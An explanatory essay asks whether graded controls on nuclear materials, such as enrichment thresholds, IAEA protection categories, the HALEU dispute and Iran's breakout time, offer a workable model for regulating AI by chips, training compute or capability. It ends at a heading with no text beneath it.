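# Graded controls on nuclear materials as a model for controlling AI capabilities

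## What does it mean to treat AI like enriched uranium?

Graded controls are rules that get stricter as the measured danger of what they control rises. The best-known example is nuclear law. Companies trade reactor fuel across borders under international inspection, while governments guard and count uranium close to bomb grade and mostly refuse to export it. Some researchers and legislators want governments to handle AI similarly, with light rules for ordinary models and strict rules for models that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Whether that could work depends on how closely AI resembles uranium in a few specific respects.

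### Uranium, enrichment and inspection

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element whose atoms differ in weight. About 99.3 percent is uranium-238, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms. Enriching uranium means raising the share of uranium-235, which is called the enrichment level. The usual method, described in *Governability-By-Design* (C.K., 2025), is to spin uranium hexafluoride gas in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter molecules containing uranium-235 from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators link thousands in cascades.

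Commercial power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to about 90 percent or more. Inspectors classify uranium below 20 percent as low-enriched and uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched, and the legal categories of nuclear material build on that division. Plutonium can also be used to make a bomb, though C.K. notes that it is much harder to handle.

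Two institutions apply this distinction internationally. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, every member except five acknowledged nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and keeps a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that these states keep nuclear material in peaceful use through counting, sealing and inspection, which are known as safeguards. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the treaty supplies the political and legal commitments and the agency supplies the technical means of verifying them. Much of the value of inspections is the warning they provide. Breakout time is the time a state would need to turn the material it holds into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*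 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies enrichment capacity as the main factor that determines it.

### Models, weights and compute

The AI systems at issue are neural networks. A trained model has a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers feed the system vast amounts of data, and a training procedure adjusts the weights step by step to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the trained weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download.

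Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and computing power (compute) as the three technical inputs to this process. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs use thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of electricity. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it. Developers also use the word "safeguards" to mean measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or being stolen. "AI safeguards" is a clearer term, because these measures have almost nothing in common with the IAEA's safeguards.

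### One use of the nuclear comparison among many

People compare AI with nuclear technology for many purposes, most of which have nothing to do with grading by level of danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about governing AI. They fall into four groups by subject: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of the four is about grading, and the closest topic is the control of physical inputs, where Hatz places the comparison between compute and uranium. Another lesson in the review also comes close: Hickey (2024) concluded from the history of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that verification will depend on making permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable.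 The comparisons with arms races, deterrence and the Manhattan Project concern how rival powers behave, and have little bearing on how a law should grade materials.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy is useful even though, as critics point out, the two technologies are very different. The works under review mostly use the comparison to supply concepts for strategic analysis, to warn of approaches that failed, or to open ambitious proposals to discussion. None of these uses requires a close likeness, so there is still something to learn from a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI.

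That argument is persuasive for the uses Hatz describes, but it does little to defend graded control. Someone who proposes light rules below a line and strict rules above it, because this worked for uranium, is proposing to transfer a policy's design, and Hatz accepts that direct transfer requires close similarity. So AI has to resemble uranium, at least in the respects on which the design depends.

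### The argument and its premises

A one-line version comes from Audrey Tang, whom the host of the University of Oxford's *AI and Democracy* (2025), a podcast episode, introduced as Taiwan's cyber ambassador at large and formerly its first digital minister. In the nuclear picture, Tang said, there is a concentration of uranium "below which everybody gets to play, above which nobody gets to play". Tang was describing the metaphor in order to contrast it with cybersecurity, where defenders assume that someone will get in and rely on drills, bug bounties and margins of safety. The line is also cruder than nuclear practice, since some states and laboratories do hold highly enriched uranium, under guard. Spelled out, the reasoning behind it goes like this:

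1. Danger rises with a property that outsiders can measure.
2. Most useful work sits at the low end of that property.
3. The dangerous end needs scarce inputs.
4. So rules can be light below a line and strict above it.

Uranium satisfies the three premises unusually well. An inspector can measure a sample's enrichment level. Power stations need only 3 to 5 percent enrichment, while reaching 90 percent takes an industrial plant. C.K. points out that the number of centrifuges in such plants and their energy use make them good targets for satellite surveillance. C.K. calls all this a happy accident. If uranium-235 had been the common isotope, or reactor designs had favoured other fuels, civilian and military material might have looked much alike, and inspectors would have needed far more intrusive methods. C.K. doesn't know how much the accident mattered, because diplomats might have based controls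 on some other property. Either way, these facts are specific to uranium, so anyone arguing for AI grades has to establish each premise separately for AI.

For AI, premise 1 raises the questions of what could stand in for the enrichment level and who could check a model's level. A measure that only the developer can take would be of limited use to a regulator. The objection that AI is a general technology, with the same abilities serving good and bad ends, challenges premise 2. Premise 3 fails if someone can turn a permitted model into a dangerous one with few resources, because the scarce inputs are then no longer a barrier. The history of limits on computers, encryption and missiles also bears on premise 3, since a control on a scarce item becomes less effective once the item is common.

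The conclusion, statement 4, needs its own evidence, because even if all three premises are true, governments could still draw the line in the wrong place or fail to enforce it. Evidence comes from how nuclear law grades materials and whether those grades have held, how chemicals and pathogens are regulated by class, and the rules that already apply to more dangerous AI models.

### Three versions: chips, training, capability

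Proposals differ on which of three things in AI corresponds to uranium, and an appendix to Sastry and colleagues' paper contains hints of all three. Its diagram compares two supply chains. In one, miners extract ore and process it into yellowcake, a concentrated powder, which an enrichment plant turns into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In the other, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability.

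In the first version of the analogy, chips are the ore, the physical input that is hard to make and possible to track. The measure is a property of the hardware, such as operations per watt, which the appendix mentions. Sastry and colleagues imagine a regime that would follow advanced chips from the factory to their final data centre, with unique identifiers and inspections. They think chips are easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, because some steps in chip-making depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But chips emit no radiation, so border guards cannot detect them as they can detect nuclear material, and inspectors cannot use techniques that rely on radiation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reprints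 the comparison in support of an international AI agency and a "Secure Chips Agreement", and predicts that the US and its allies will very probably strengthen their export controls in any case, which would keep that option open. However, a rule about chips does not sort AI models by danger, because the same hardware can train both harmless and harmful models.

The second version treats training as enrichment, and training compute as the enrichment level. This changes the role of the chips. Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that chips process data, so a chip is more like a centrifuge and a data centre more like an enrichment plant. Lawmakers have already set thresholds for training compute. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP,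 and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a much stricter form. States would prohibit any training run above a set amount of compute, gather all but the smaller clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track chip production so that new chips go only to these centres, and submit to international verification. They would still let people run existing systems, on the judgement that these are not catastrophically dangerous. A regime that also had to control catastrophically dangerous models would have to monitor even small clusters able to run them. The plan also restricts research that would weaken the compute threshold, a restriction with no real counterpart in enrichment limits. Uranium enriched to 19 percent is as far from weapons grade now as it was in 1970, but better algorithms extract more ability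 from the same number of operations, so a fixed compute threshold permits increasingly dangerous models over time.

The third version grades capability itself. Evaluators test what a finished model can do, and stricter rules apply once it reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have policies of this type. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal AI hazard levels, an idea it borrows from nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. Anthropic also argues for regulation that becomes stricter as capability rises. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of when developers should release weights, calls such a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can deserve different treatment if attackers already have a substitute for one of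 them, or if one would help defenders more.

Uranium's enrichment level is what inspectors measure, it tracks the danger, and raising it is the expensive step. In AI, these properties are split among different things. Chips are scarce, training compute is easy to count, and the danger lies in capability. Evidence for one version of the analogy therefore does not carry over to the others. For example, a perfect register of chips would not show whether anyone can measure a model's ability to help with a pathogen. The version based on capability is closest to what premise 1 requires, and training compute is a proxy for capability.

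Sastry and colleagues count the release of model weights among the most serious limits of the nuclear analogy. Published information about bomb design has often been insufficient for building a bomb, because the builder still needs the material. But published weights let a person with moderate technical skill use a model without training it. Controls on chips or training runs can then no longer restrict that model, and only a rule on the model itself, applied before release, could have prevented its spread.

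### The five parts of a graded control

To work, any version of graded control needs a measure, a threshold, duties at each level, a way to check compliance, and a procedure for revising the threshold. Uranium controls and a compute-based regime for AI meet these requirements as follows.

| Part | Uranium | AI, by training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Enrichment level | Operations used in training |
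| Line | 20 percent uranium-235 | 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act |
| Duties | Inspection below the line; heavier guarding and frequent refusal above it | Extra duties for developers above the line |
| Checking | IAEA counts, seals and inspections | Reports from developers and cloud companies; in stricter plans, monitored data centres |
| Revision | Little need, since the physics is fixed | Frequent, since algorithms and chips improve |

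Nuclear grades govern both how a holder must protect material and who may have it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that company frameworks and compute thresholds set developers' duties as capability rises but barely address who downstream may obtain the capability. The paper proposes tiers of access based on the same thresholds. An AI grade would need something like these tiers to cover both protection and access, as a nuclear grade does.

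Nuclear controls are least useful as a model for how to revise AI controls. Sastry and colleagues warn that thresholds and control lists become too loose when a new technology falls outside them, and too strict when a controlled item is openly sold. They recommend a review at least once a year. By comparison, American law requires a review of its list of dangerous pathogens and toxins at least every two years.

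A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), divides restricted AI research into a controlled class and a prohibited class. It leaves research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted, provided the work does not advance general abilities towards superintelligence. A standing division of the treaty's technical body could interpret the boundary between the two classes and move it as conditions change. This would keep the boundary up to date, but governments would be agreeing to a limit that the division could later change, on a technology they all want.

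## How are nuclear materials graded?

Regulators grade nuclear material by how useful it would be to someone building a bomb. For uranium, this depends mostly on enrichment, but also on the amount and, in one American scheme, the chemical form. The grade determines how heavily the owner must guard the material. A related set of figures determines how soon international inspectors should be able to notice that some is missing.

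### Why enrichment matters

A bomb needs at least a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons that could have split atoms of uranium-235, so less enriched uranium has a larger critical mass. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that the size can quickly become impractical for a weapon. Ordinary reactor fuel, which is 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), writing in *Science*, estimate that one becomes possible at around 6 percent, although the mass needed at that level would be prohibitive.

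A formula from 1954 gives an idea of how steeply the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear explosion falls as enrichment rises. Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to know how much uranium the country could safely export. He estimated the least that could produce a one-kiloton nuclear explosion as M = 2 / C¹·⁷, where M is kilograms of uranium and C is the share that is uranium-235. *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) reprints the formula and works through it. The formula gives about 31 kg at 20 percent and 2.3 kg at 93 percent. At 10 percent it gives 100 kg, though Hafstad warned that it was of limited use at such low levels. Between 10 and 93 percent, the total falls more than fortyfold, mostly because there is less uranium-238, while the amount of uranium-235 falls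 only about fivefold.

The curve is steep, but it has no step at 20 percent or anywhere else, so physics alone does not determine where to draw a line. J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1984 that highly enriched uranium "is really a whole area of different materials" and warned against seeing it in black and white (quoted in Cosgrove and Read, 2024, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*).

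### The three categories of physical protection

The fifth revision of the IAEA's recommendations for guarding nuclear material (INFCIRC/225, 2011) sorts material into three categories. The table below covers material that has not been in a reactor. The uranium figures count only the weight of the uranium-235 in the material.

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
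| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium at 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium at 10 to under 20 percent | Never | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Enriched uranium under 10 percent | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |
| Where the owner keeps it | An inner area inside a protected area | A protected area | A limited access area |

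Each higher category adds to the duties of the one below it. For Category III, the operator has to control who enters the area. Category II adds a protected area with a physical barrier, intrusion alarms, searches and guards. Category I material belongs in a further enclosure inside the protected area, where nobody should work unobserved. Operators often ensure this by requiring two people to be present. According to Kemp and colleagues, Category II protection aims to detect a theft early, while Category I protection has to prevent it.

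National regulators turn these recommendations into binding rules. For prevention, American rules require sites with Category I material to hold tactical drills and at least one exercise a year in which the guards fight off a mock attack. Even the top grade is subject to arguments about cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States, has proposed cutting these exercises from four a year to at most three.

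In the table, the category of uranium depends on both its enrichment and its quantity. Highly enriched uranium containing 5 kg of uranium-235 is in Category I, while the same material containing 900 g is in Category III. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent can be no higher than Category II, whatever the quantity.

This produces an odd result at the 20 percent boundary. At exactly 20 percent enrichment, 25 kg of uranium contains 5 kg of uranium-235 and belongs in Category I. At 19.75 percent, the same 25 kg contains 4.94 kg of uranium-235 and belongs in Category III, because Category II begins at 10 kg for that enrichment band. The material drops two categories over a quarter of a percentage point, which hardly affects what anyone could do with the metal. Any threshold creates some drop like this, but this one is large, and reactor designers know where it is.

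The recommendations also let a state lower used reactor fuel by one category while its radiation stays above a set level, because a thief who approached such fuel without shielding would be badly hurt. The grade of this fuel therefore depends on how hard it is to steal as well as on what it could be made into.

### Significant quantities and detection times

Governments use physical protection to defend nuclear material against thieves. The IAEA's safeguards address the risk that a government will divert material from its own power stations, and they use a separate set of numbers.

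The International Atomic Energy Agency's central measure is the significant quantity, which it defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This amount includes material that would be lost in processing. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that people often mistake it for the minimum needed for a bomb. For each quantity, the agency sets a goal for how soon inspectors should be able to detect that it is missing, based on roughly how long the owner would need to turn the material into weapon parts.

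| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months if it is still in used fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months if irradiated |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The agency calls the first two "direct use" materials. Low-enriched uranium is "indirect use" because its owner would have to enrich it further before making a weapon. That would take time, so the agency can set a goal of one year. This would be far too slow if uranium enriched to just under 20 percent could go straight into a bomb. Fichtlscherer (2025), in *Weapon Usability of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, identifies the assumption that further enrichment is needed as the one now in dispute.

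An inspectorate can measure enrichment precisely, but its threshold quantities may also depend partly on its assumptions about the adversary and on what it can afford to check. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that Moore describes as chronically short, and member states would have to agree to pay. Brown and Glaser find a similar gap for uranium. The 25 kg in the IAEA's definition is 4 to 12 times the amount of uranium-235 that Hafstad's formula gives, although the formula assumes a very small explosion and a skilled builder.

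### Grading by form

The US Department of Energy, which owns the country's weapons material, adds a third dimension: attractiveness, or how easily someone could turn a material into a weapon. The department scores it in the graded safeguards table of a 2011 order on nuclear material control. A kilogram of uranium-235 can be in different categories depending on whether it is pure metal or scattered through process waste.

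| Attractiveness level | What it includes | Where Category I begins, in uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Assembled weapons | Any amount |
| B | Pure products, such as weapon components and metal ingots | 5 kg |
| C | High-grade material, such as oxides and fuel elements | 20 kg |
| D | Low-grade material, such as residues that need long processing | Never; Category II begins at 50 kg |
| E | Everything else, including uranium below 20 percent | Never; always Category IV, the lowest |

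The attractiveness score corrects a weakness in the IAEA's table, which treats an ingot of highly enriched uranium the same as that uranium dissolved in a dilute solution. But the score requires more judgement, because an inspector can measure enrichment with an instrument but has to decide what counts as "extensive" processing. The table that uses the score also still has a cutoff at 20 percent enrichment, below which form and quantity make no difference.

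Anyone copying nuclear grading for AI should therefore look for counterparts to all three dimensions. The usual shorthand, a single percentage threshold, leaves out two of them.

### Where the 20 percent line came from

President Eisenhower offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. In August 1954 the US National Security Council told agencies to support research reactors abroad, with fuel "of less than weapons grade". Hafstad pointed out that the phrase had no official definition, and his memorandum tried to supply one.

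Hafstad recommended letting countries have any amount of uranium enriched up to 10 percent, which Los Alamos considered unsuitable for a practical weapon. Between 10 and 20 percent, a country could have only as much as his formula allowed, which was 31 kg at 20 percent. He accepted that in theory that amount might be enough for one small weapon, but thought making it would take "the utmost ingenuity".

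The 20 percent limit was a compromise with reactor engineering. American research reactors ran on uranium enriched to 93 percent. A foreign reactor using 20 percent fuel would need only about 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than an American one. Hafstad thought this would not sacrifice much in cost or usefulness. Brown and Glaser conclude that the 20 percent limit protected the reactors' performance, while the ceiling on quantity made up for the extra risk.

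The ceiling did not last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold several larger ones with 20 to 30 kg of uranium in each core, so one refuelling could take a country over 31 kg. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20 percent limit as well and began exporting weapons-grade fuel, almost 2.7 tons in 1967 alone and nearly 18 tons in all by 1978. The Soviet Union also exported weapons-grade fuel. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' post *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), the two powers used research reactors to win allies and supplied about forty states without nuclear weapons.

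India's first nuclear test, in 1974, led the United States to bring back the 20 percent enrichment limit for new reactor exports. In 1978 it also started a programme to develop low-enriched fuel for research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium. Brown and Glaser found no sign that anyone considered bringing back the limit on quantity. By 1980, an international study led by the IAEA described 20 percent as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. Hafstad, however, had called 10 percent safe in any quantity and 20 percent acceptable only in small amounts.

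American domestic rules also adopted a 20 percent threshold. After a study in the mid-1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission exempted uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, in any quantity, from its security rules. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took 20 percent as the lower limit of weapons-usable uranium in 1979. Kemp and colleagues cannot say why the exemption was made, because the details are still classified. They suggest that material between 10 and 20 percent was then rare and that research reactors held too little of it to matter. The industry representatives who advised the commission also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made this uranium a minor problem by comparison. If this explanation is right, the exemption was reasonable under the conditions the commission expected.

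### Fuel just under the line

Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent is now called high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, and its market is growing. Many proposed small reactors need it. Most designers favour 19.75 percent, as close to the 20 percent limit as they can safely get, because more uranium-235 makes almost every design problem easier. Each core would hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. In 2018 the industry's lobbying organisation asked the US government to make more than a hundred tons a year available by late in the decade, and Congress has since put billions of dollars into enrichment and demonstration reactors.

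Kemp and colleagues argue that the old exemption has become dangerous as a result. They estimate that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred to about 1,000 kg enriched to 19.75 percent could match or exceed the power of the Hiroshima bomb. A single reactor might hold that much. They recommend either keeping power reactor fuel below a limit of 10 to 12 percent or giving large amounts of HALEU Category I protection. They also want US weapons experts to study the question again and an independent body to check the work. Without such restrictions, they say, countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". Even if that is too strong, a state with centrifuges would start with much of the enrichment work already done.

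In reply, Cosgrove and Read doubt that the simple yield formula behind the estimate works for uranium this dilute. Kemp and colleagues cite Mark as confirming that uranium is usable in weapons down to 10 percent, but Cosgrove and Read quote him more fully. He said that such a device was possible to imagine "on paper", and that the penalties in design would be "quite tremendous". His remarks are better evidence that such a weapon is possible than that it is practical. Cosgrove and Read concede that nobody can quantify the difficulty without classified information. They consider a new study reasonable but reject the presumption that it should end in a lower limit.

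Cosgrove and Read have a stronger case on cost. Kemp and colleagues say in a single sentence that many designs could go ahead under a lower limit with "only modest economic consequences", and cite the proceedings of one workshop. Cosgrove and Read object that the workshop was about microreactors, which are a niche, and hardly discussed enrichment. By their account, the larger reactors that use fuel in tiny coated spheres could probably run on uranium enriched to below 10 percent, but the smaller ones could not. Fast reactors, such as TerraPower's Natrium design, need more than 12 percent if they run on uranium. A lower limit would rule them out or push them towards plutonium, which might well be worse for proliferation.

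The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, countered that research reactors around the world have used HALEU for over 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion, and that IAEA inspections have worked. This record offers limited reassurance, because those reactors held small amounts and the warning concerns reactors that hold tonnes. The society's other main objection is stronger. It argued that the categories are international, and that the United States could damage the cooperation on which the system relies if it redrew them alone.

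In response, Jill Hruby, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote in January 2025 that her agency was finalising plans for a National Academies report. NNSA (2025) listed the relevant factors as reactor type, enrichment level, quantity and fuel form, which is closer to the department's own graded table than to a single cutoff. Maize reported in *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* that the nuclear industry was pushing back against the study.

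Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since proposed a more modest change. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman, 2025) would leave the 20 percent line alone and put HALEU in Category I once it contains about 20 kg of uranium-235, which at 19.75 percent enrichment is roughly 100 kg of uranium. Reactor designers could keep their fuel but would pay for more guards. The proposal would in effect restore Hafstad's second rule, the limit on quantity, as a trigger for protection instead of a ban on exports. In *Declassified cable reinforces proliferation concerns*, an article he wrote for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2025, Lyman found further support for his view in a nearly 50-year-old cable.

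In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an even milder change, which would keep HALEU in Category II but add to the security duties for that category. The standard for detecting theft would change from "early" to "prompt" detection, and sites would have to delay anyone trying to carry off material in bulk. The commission admits that the existing rules date from 1979 and that those for Category II had fallen behind. After the attacks of September 2001, it ordered extra security for fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but it developed no such measures for Category II because only research and other non-power reactors held that material at the time.

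The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) criticises most of the wider proposal, which would let power stations reduce their armed guards, but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". Lyman, the industry's most persistent critic on the subject, works for the group, so this is at least a partial concession. The provision was apparently not yet in force in late October, when the commission finalised a different rule, on licensing evidence. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls that rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

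This dispute shows that nuclear grades can need revision even though the physics has not changed since 1954. The amounts of material in circulation have grown, computer tools for designing weapons have spread, and useful work that once needed uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent now needs almost 20 percent. The second premise of graded control, that most useful work uses low-grade material, was true of twentieth-century reactors but is becoming less true. Revision also gets harder with time, because every plant and reactor designed around 19.75 percent makes a lower limit more expensive to adopt. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the Department of Energy has awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity.

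## Has nuclear grading worked?

Nuclear grading has worked fairly well against theft and the spread of bomb-grade reactor fuel, but less well against governments that own enrichment plants. Part of the reason is the scale itself, because most of the work of making uranium weapons-grade is done by the time it reaches the 20 percent line.

### Most of the work comes before the line

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment as separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac first treated the problem in 1941, by assigning a value to uranium according to its mix of isotopes. As Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, explain, the value of one kilogram in which a share x is uranium-235 is

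V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

This is zero for an even mixture and grows as the uranium gets closer to being purely one isotope or the other. An enrichment plant turns feed into a richer product and a poorer waste. The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

Separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Since no uranium-235 is lost, F = P × (p − w) / (f − w), and W = F − P.

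Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711 percent uranium-235, leaves waste at 0.3 percent and makes one kilogram of product at 5 percent. It needs 11.44 kg of feed and leaves 10.44 kg of waste. The values per kilogram are 2.65 for the product, 5.77 for the waste and 4.87 for the feed, so the enrichment takes about 7.2 separative work units. The same calculation for higher enrichment levels gives the following results.

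| Enrichment level | Natural uranium needed per kg of product | Work per kg of product | Work per kg of uranium-235 in it | Share of the effort for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 11 kg | 7 units | 144 units | 67 percent |
| 20 percent | 48 kg | 38 units | 192 units | 89 percent |
| 60 percent | 145 kg | 125 units | 209 units | 97 percent |
| 90 percent | 218 kg | 193 units | 214 units | 100 percent |

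A bomb requires a certain amount of uranium-235, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. The third column exaggerates the step from 5 to 90 percent, because a kilogram at 90 percent also contains 18 times as much uranium-235. Producing ordinary reactor fuel, at 5 percent, takes two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and producing uranium at 20 percent takes almost nine-tenths.

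This is because enrichment removes most of the unwanted uranium-238 before the uranium is rich enough for a power station. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5 percent has 19, and uranium enriched to 20 percent has only 4. *Another Dirac* (2010) likens the uranium-235 atoms to needles that become easier to see as the feed gets richer.

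An operator willing to waste some uranium can reduce the remaining work further. The IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235 is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent. Making that much from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units, compared with about 62 when starting from 60 percent and leaving the waste at 20 percent.

A limit on purity alone therefore does little to stop an owner of centrifuges from making a bomb. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just big enough to fuel one large power reactor, which takes about 109,000 units of enrichment work a year. Starting from natural uranium, that plant could instead make enough weapons-grade uranium for 20 bombs a year. Starting from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent, it could make enough for 52, or for 85 if the owner accepted more waste. The last figure assumes a large store of fuel, since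 85 bombs would use up about three and a half years of the plant's normal output. To keep an owner of low-enriched uranium far from a bomb, a regulator therefore has to limit the stockpile and the number of centrifuges as well as the enrichment level. AI rules would have a similar gap if people could easily turn a permitted model into a dangerous one.

### The limits in the 2015 Iran deal

Breakout time combines these quantities. It is roughly the separative work remaining divided by the work a state's centrifuges can do in a year. A larger or more highly enriched stockpile shortens it, as do more centrifuges.

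The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), the nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, limited all three. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limit on material was 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. About a third of that weight is fluorine, which leaves roughly 203 kg of uranium containing 7.4 kg of uranium-235. That is less than a third of a significant quantity, so Iran could not have made a bomb from its permitted stock alone, however many centrifuges it ran, and would have had to enrich natural uranium too.

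The limit on centrifuges made enriching uranium for a bomb slow. According to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, the deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060 centrifuges, all of the oldest type and at one site. If each did about one unit of enrichment work a year, they would take about a year to do the 5,360 units needed for one bomb. This rough calculation matches the official American estimate that breakout would take at least a year under the deal. In late 2013, it would have taken two to three months.

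Iran had made the agreed reductions by January 2016, when the nuclear deal took effect. It had given up 98 percent of its enriched uranium and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Inspectors also monitored centrifuge workshops and uranium concentrate more closely than under ordinary safeguards.

The deal's terms went well beyond ordinary nuclear law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, and a member that enriches uranium above 20 percent under inspection mainly faces more frequent checks. The caps were also temporary. The limit on centrifuges was to last ten years and the 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling fifteen, so breakout time would have begun to shrink in January 2026 even if everyone had complied.

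### From 3.67 to 60 percent

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments one at a time, and from July 2019 inspectors found it exceeding the deal's limits. In February 2021 it stopped applying the deal altogether. By then it was enriching uranium to 20 percent, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent.

In December 2024 Iran began to feed two groups of centrifuges at Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain, with uranium at 20 percent instead of 5 percent, while the product stayed at 60 percent. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the output at over 34 kg a month, enough for a significant quantity about every five weeks. A kilogram at 60 percent takes about 17 separative work units from 5 percent feed if the waste is at 2 percent, but only about 4 from 20 percent feed if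 the waste is at 5 percent. Iran could speed up production without adding centrifuges because it had already done most of the separative work in making the 20 percent feed.

American estimates of breakout time fell accordingly. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week". These estimates are plausible. Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges, and even if each did only one unit a year, together they could have done the last 62 units in little more than a day, although reconnecting the machines would have added time.

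Some of Iran's nuclear progress could not be reversed. *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Iran could dilute or export material and dismantle centrifuges, but would keep what it had learned from running advanced machines. State Department officials therefore thought a return to the nuclear deal would no longer put Iran a full year away from having enough material for a bomb.

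The Congressional Research Service says that breakout time does not accurately measure Iran's weapons capability. It covers only the time needed to make the uranium. Building a working device would have taken about another year, according to American estimates in 2022, or several months, according to the top US general in 2023. The one-year breakout estimate also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, though the US government had long thought secret ones more likely. A State Department official admitted that the figure had been "helpful in explaining the deal and selling it politically". Still, breakout time measures the step that limits on uranium and centrifuges can change, and the one-year target was meant to give other governments time to respond.

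The grades worked as a warning system in Iran's case. Inspectors measured and reported each rise in enrichment, including the rise to 60 percent. Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have enriched uranium to that level. Other governments had years of warning, but neither sanctions nor talks brought the level back down.

### Inspection after the strikes

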